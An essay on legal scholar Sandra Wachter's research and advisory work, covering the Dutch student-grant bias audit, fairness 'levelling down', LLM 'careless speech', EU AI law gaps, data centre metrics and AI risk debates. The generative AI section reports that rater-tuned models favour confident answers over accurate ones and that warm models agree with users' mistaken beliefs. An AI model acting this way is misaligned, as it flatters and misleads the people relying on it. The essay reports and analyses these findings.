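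In 2021 Wachter won her second O²RB Excellence in Impact Award, for her influence on law, policy and business practice around the ethical use of AI. Amazon's adoption of CDD was the most concrete recent example. *Computer Weekly* also named her a rising star among women in UK technology that year. She became Professor of Technology and Regulation in 2022.

### The Dutch student grants

The OII says that CDD helped to uncover bias in Dutch education in 2024, and that the education minister apologised. The case concerned DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students living away from their parents received more money, and DUO visited some of them at home to check their claims.

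DUO used a risk score to help choose which students to visit. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an audit by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, found that the score came from a simple set of rules, not AI. Students received points for their type of education, age and how close they lived to their parents. Staff then selected students from the scored list. The score did not use ethnic origin. DUO held no data on it, so the national statistics office later supplied group figures covering more than 300,000 students.

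Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed those figures. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be labelled high-risk by the score, and three times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. Among students labelled high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background.

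This last comparison works like CDD, because it allows for the risk category. It also shows the danger of choosing the wrong factor, since an auditor who looked only within risk categories would have found the disparity in the staff's selections but missed the bias in the score, which penalised vocational students and those who lived near their parents. DUO could point out that its process found misuse in 38.9 per cent of the cases it checked in 2014, against 3.6 per cent in a random sample. But the auditors found too little statistical support for using age or type of education in the score. A court deciding whether the disparity was justified would have to weigh such facts, which no disparity measure includes.

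The OII's account oversimplifies what happened. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the project's online repository, describes the method as "demographic parity plots" and does not mention CDD. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had apologised for indirect discrimination by 1 March 2024, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). That apology followed an investigation by the consultancy PwC. The statistics on students' origins arrived only in May, so the later analysis showed how large the bias was but did not prompt the first apology. Algorithm Audit's timeline lists apologies again on 22 May, when its second report reached parliament. In November the government announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

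### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), first circulated soon after Wachter's promotion, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell warned that many methods for making software fair do so by "levelling down", which means making the better-off group, or sometimes every group, worse off instead of improving results for the group that was doing badly.

Suppose a screening program finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group of patients and 70 of every 100 in another. Its developers can't quickly improve the lower figure, so they make the program less sensitive for the first group until it finds 70 there too. The program now satisfies a measure that requires equal detection rates, but it misses 20 more cancers per 100 in the first group and finds no more in the second.

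Wachter and her co-authors traced the problem to measures based only on the gap between groups, and found that researchers rarely did the analysis needed to justify levelling down. They proposed looking at the harm people suffer. Under this approach, a regulator might require the program to find at least 85 of every 100 cancers in every group, and the developers could not meet that requirement by making the program worse.

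Defenders of group measures can reply that a measure only shows a gap, and that the developers chose a bad way to close it. Where a university has a fixed number of places, any place taken from one group goes to another. An equality rule can also give a company a reason to collect better data on patients it has neglected. That last argument is persuasive while a product is in development, but much less so once doctors are using it, because weakening the program is then quicker and cheaper than improving it. The warning applies to CDD too, since a lender could bring its CDD to zero by refusing more men. This is another reason to treat CDD as evidence, as its proponents intended, and not as a target.

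The OII says that the NHS and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, are using the findings to revise how they license devices. Because this work is internal, outsiders cannot easily tell what has changed. The NHS is also not fully independent of the research, because the health department helped to fund the GET programme through NHSX, its former digital unit. But the argument matters most in medicine, because a device that works equally badly for everyone can pass a test of equality and still lead to deaths.

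## Generative AI, the Potsdam chair and public advice, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and its answers can be wrong in ways that readers don't notice. Because ChatGPT mostly gives people information, its errors fit existing legal categories less easily than a loan refusal by software, which can be treated as an automated decision or indirect discrimination. Within a year Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were writing about how such errors might harm science, and then about whether the law forbids them.

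### Models as translators

In *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell blamed the errors on how developers build these models. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, where facts are mixed with jokes, fiction and mistakes. The more often a claim appears in that text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. Developers then have people rate the model's answers, and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. Raters can catch obvious falsehoods but are rarely experts in the subject, so a fluent, confident answer tends to score well whether or not it is right, and any accuracy is incidental.

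The three researchers recommended that scientists stop asking models for facts and instead use them to convert text that a person has already checked, for example by turning bullet points into prose. They called this "zero-shot translation", where "zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model for that particular conversion. The user can compare the output with the source to see whether the model added anything.

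As an example, in October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the GDPR, and the summary wrongly listed explicit consent as a requirement for processing personal data. They then gave it a list of facts from the UK data protection regulator's guidance and asked it to turn them into a summary. The second summary correctly listed consent as one of several legal grounds.

One pair of prompts shows that the error can happen but not how often, and today's models are far better than ChatGPT 3.5. Mittelstadt and colleagues also admitted that supplying the text doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. For instance, a model that writes code for an obscure software library may invent functions the library doesn't have unless the user includes its documentation. They asked whether scientists should want to delegate writing and critical thinking at all.

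Many chatbots now search for sources before they answer and summarise what they find, which is close to what the paper recommended. But the advice now looks too strict as a general limit on science. If a researcher can check a result independently, by running the code or having a computer verify the proof, it matters much less how the model arrived at it.

### Careless speech and the duty to tell the truth

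In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) named the broader problem "careless speech", meaning plausible but inaccurate, incomplete or biased output from language models. They drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, and bullshitters, who are indifferent to it.

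Wachter and her colleagues saw more danger in subtly misleading answers than in obvious inventions. For example, a student who asks a chatbot what caused the First World War might get the most common account, stated confidently, with no sign that historians disagree. Nothing in that account is quite false, but the researchers argued that if millions of people get similar answers, public knowledge becomes poorer and more uniform over time.

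This is a prediction, and they conceded that such harm is hard to measure. Research that the Oxford Internet Institute publicised in 2026 supports parts of it. Models trained to be warm and empathetic tended to be less accurate and to agree more readily with users' mistaken beliefs. AI tools for writing and editing social media posts introduced hidden biases that can spread through online networks. Neither finding shows that public knowledge has declined.

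The law already covers many kinds of harmful speech. If a chatbot recommends eating glass, or invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim may have a claim against the company behind it. Careless speech often has no such victim, so Wachter and colleagues looked for laws that require anyone to tell the truth whether or not a falsehood harms a particular person. They searched European human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the EU's existing and proposed liability rules.

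They found some duties of this kind for particular professions, sectors and state institutions, but few for private companies, and many were too vague or aspirational to enforce. The duties cover platforms or people "but not hybrids such as chatbots", according to *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, a Scimex summary for journalists. Chatbot providers differ from platforms because they supply the system that composes the answers instead of hosting what users write.

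The most promising precedent they found was a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A businessman had complained that Google's search box completed his name with the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content and held that the company could be liable for them. A chatbot's answers are similar, because they also come from a company's software and reflect what other people have written. However, the court did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, only to act once it knew of a violation. That rule helps people who notice and report damaging suggestions about themselves, but it does little about misleading answers that nobody reports, such as a half-truth about chemistry.

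Wachter and her co-authors proposed a new legal duty for providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable knowledge and draw on a plural, representative range of sources. In its announcement of the paper, the University of Oxford (2024) mentioned fact checking and confidence scores among the possible measures. Wachter said in the announcement that current incentives reward companies for reducing their liability and maximising profit "rather than making the technology more truthful".

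Any such duty requires somebody to decide what is true. This is easy for the legal grounds in the GDPR and much harder for the economic effects of immigration. A government that can fine a company for untrue answers can also press it to drop inconvenient ones. Wachter and her colleagues propose opening the process to the public, so that no company decides privately what is true. Their concern is reasonable, since companies already settle such questions when they choose training data and write instructions for raters.

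But involving the public does not remove the difficulty, because a majority can be wrong. The proposal's two standards can also conflict, since a representative range of sources may include a popular belief that reliable knowledge contradicts. The duty would be safer if it governed providers' practices, such as testing for accuracy and showing uncertainty, and did not let officials rule on individual answers. No EU law yet contains a general duty of this kind.

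### Gaps in the EU's AI laws

Wachter made a broader argument as sole author of *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology that the Oxford Internet Institute publicised in August 2024. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Wachter argued that lobbying by technology companies and member states had weakened the Act.

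Wachter objected to the EU AI Act's reliance on self-certification, since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. She thought regulators had too little power to investigate, and that the exceptions for companies and public authorities were too broad. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, but does not ban its use by police. She also criticized two companion laws on liability for focusing on material harm, such as injury and damaged property. They would give little help to someone who suffers discrimination or loses money because of faulty software.

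The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties for high-risk systems due to apply two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the GDPR. In June 2026 Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking EU AI policy* that the package was "set to weaken regulatory restrictions" to the detriment of fundamental rights and environmental protections.

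The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue under national law when AI harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October. Claimants are worse off than they would have been under the flawed version Wachter criticised, because they have to prove their case under national rules that mostly predate AI.

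The EU did adopt the other liability law, a revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but still not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so her criticism holds.

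### The Humboldt Professorship

Wachter held a Distinguished Fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the digital society, from 5 to 16 June 2023, according to the institute's *Prof. Sandra Wachter*. CognitionX gave her its AI ethics award for a second time the same year.

In June 2024 the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation announced that she would receive a Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence, a German award that funds a university to recruit a leading researcher from abroad. The federal research ministry provides the award's 3.5 million euros. The University of Potsdam nominated her together with the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI), a computing institute financed by the foundation of Hasso Plattner, a co-founder of the software company SAP. She started in 2025, on 1 March according to HPI's *Two new professors for the HPI*, as head of a new department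 called Technology and Regulation. She was the second Humboldt professor at the faculty that HPI and the university run jointly.

Wachter works as a lawyer among computer scientists at HPI. The Humboldt Foundation expects her to help redirect the institute's data and AI research towards fairness and explainability, and to develop practical regulatory procedures. It emphasises medical uses and expects her to work closely with HPI's digital health researchers and its research division at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Her group's earlier warning about levelling down is relevant to this work.

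Wachter stayed at Oxford. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile, which includes press items from as late as November 2025, lists both chairs as current.

### Advisory roles

The same profile lists twelve affiliations, including UNESCO, a European Parliament working group on AI liability, a World Bank task force on access to justice and technology, a World Economic Forum council on values, ethics and innovation, and a British police ethics guidance group. The Humboldt Foundation also lists a working group on security, privacy, law and ethics at Lernende Systeme, a German government-funded AI platform. Her memberships show that these bodies wanted her advice, but not what she advised or whether they followed it.

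The UK Parliament published a transcript of Wachter's evidence to a committee on police technology. She told the members that anyone adopting a technology should first decide its purpose, and noted that technology can make decisions faster and cheaper. The transcript does not show whether her advice affected any police force. Her clearest influence has come through published research, such as the bias measure that Amazon adopted.

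The Humboldt Foundation writes that Wachter "helped shape the regulatory discussion" on the AI Act. That is fair, since she published on the law and spoke about it often while legislators were negotiating. Some accounts credit her with helping to shape the Act itself, but showing that would require more specific evidence, such as an amendment that followed one of her proposals. The Act's right to explanation resembles what she and her co-authors wanted in 2017, but many other people wanted it too. Her Yale article is evidence against a large role, because it describes a law that lobbyists had weakened on points she cared about. Her work on AI liability for the European Parliament did not lead to an AI Liability Directive, since the EU never passed one.

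### Data centres

The Digital Omnibus and the growth of generative AI shifted Wachter's attention from individual decisions towards the burden the industry places on the public. In *The efficiency paradox in EU data centre policy*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) criticised the EU's rules on reporting data centres' energy and water use. The figures operators must report include power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. WUE is the site's water use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

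A ratio can improve while consumption rises sharply. Suppose a data centre uses 120 gigawatt-hours a year, of which 100 go to computing, giving a PUE of 1.2. If the operator doubles the computing and total use rises to 230, the PUE falls to 230 / 200 = 1.15. The site looks more efficient but takes almost twice as much electricity from the local grid. Cheaper computing can also encourage more use, which cancels the savings. Improving one of the two ratios can also worsen the other, because some cooling systems save electricity by evaporating water.

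Onitiu and colleagues want new rules requiring operators to report such trade-offs, and they want the results tracked over time. Defenders of the ratios could reply that PUE was meant only to compare how well engineers run a site, and that operators already report their total consumption. But according to the law firm Philip Lee, a draft EU regulation would use PUE and WUE to award data centres a public sustainability label. A growing site could then advertise a better label while putting more strain on its neighbours' water supply.

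### Existential risk and public money

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, warned publicly about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied in *No need to wait for the future* that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems.

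Researchers who put catastrophic risk first think this order is backwards. They argue that a regulator can compensate someone refused by biased software and correct the software, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills most people or takes control away from them. Safeguards must therefore exist before anyone is sure they are necessary. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reported in May 2024 that 25 leading AI scientists considered the world's response inadequate, given how fast AI might progress. Companies' own statements strengthen this case. Fortune (2026), covering a campaign to have AI recognised as a security threat, quoted a supporter who said leading companies were racing towards superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat".

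Calling this argument "sci-fi" was a weak reply even in 2023, and it is weaker now that models are more capable. The two sets of concerns also compete less than the comment implied, since outside auditors, for instance, could check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

Wachter became gloomier as the EU loosened its rules. In an Oxford Internet Institute (2025) podcast in January 2025, she called the previous couple of years of AI regulation "really exciting". In *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* (Computer Weekly, 8 July 2026), she wrote that she had always believed good laws could make AI improve people's lives, but was now "less sure". She compared AI founders to Perseus, whom people remember as a self-made hero although the gods lent him his sword, shield and winged shoes.

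Wachter argues that the public subsidizes AI companies with tax breaks, direct funding, land, water, electricity and data. She also counts deregulation as a subsidy, since people who lose legal protection bear costs that companies would otherwise have to pay. She says that when governments relax a rule, they rarely ask how many people will face discrimination or lose the means to seek redress.

The article drew on *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), a paper that Royal Society Open Science accepted in August. The paper proposes that companies seeking subsidies should have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and that policymakers should hold them to those predictions. It takes three sources of happiness from psychology: relatedness (close bonds with other people and with nature), competence and autonomy. Wachter and her colleagues see AI as a threat to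 all three, for example when chatbots replace friends or students lose skills by relying on AI.

It would be hard to carry out. Happiness depends on many things besides one company's product, so a company could make an optimistic forecast and blame something else if the forecast proved wrong. Calling deregulation a subsidy also assumes that the old rule was right, which is often the point in dispute. And Wachter's description of AI as "a technology of dubious value" is hard to reconcile with the number of people who choose to use it. But the demand for a return on public money doesn't depend on that description. It is easiest to apply to direct grants, because governments can already attach conditions to them.

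In October 2026 Wachter and Mittelstadt connected this demand to the warnings they had dismissed three years earlier. They argued in *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) that while AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. That argument holds whether or not the warnings are correct. But a happiness test would not address the danger itself, because a model can please its users and still help someone build a weapon. The working paper proposes happiness as a third goal for EU policy, so governments would still need separate rules on catastrophic risk.
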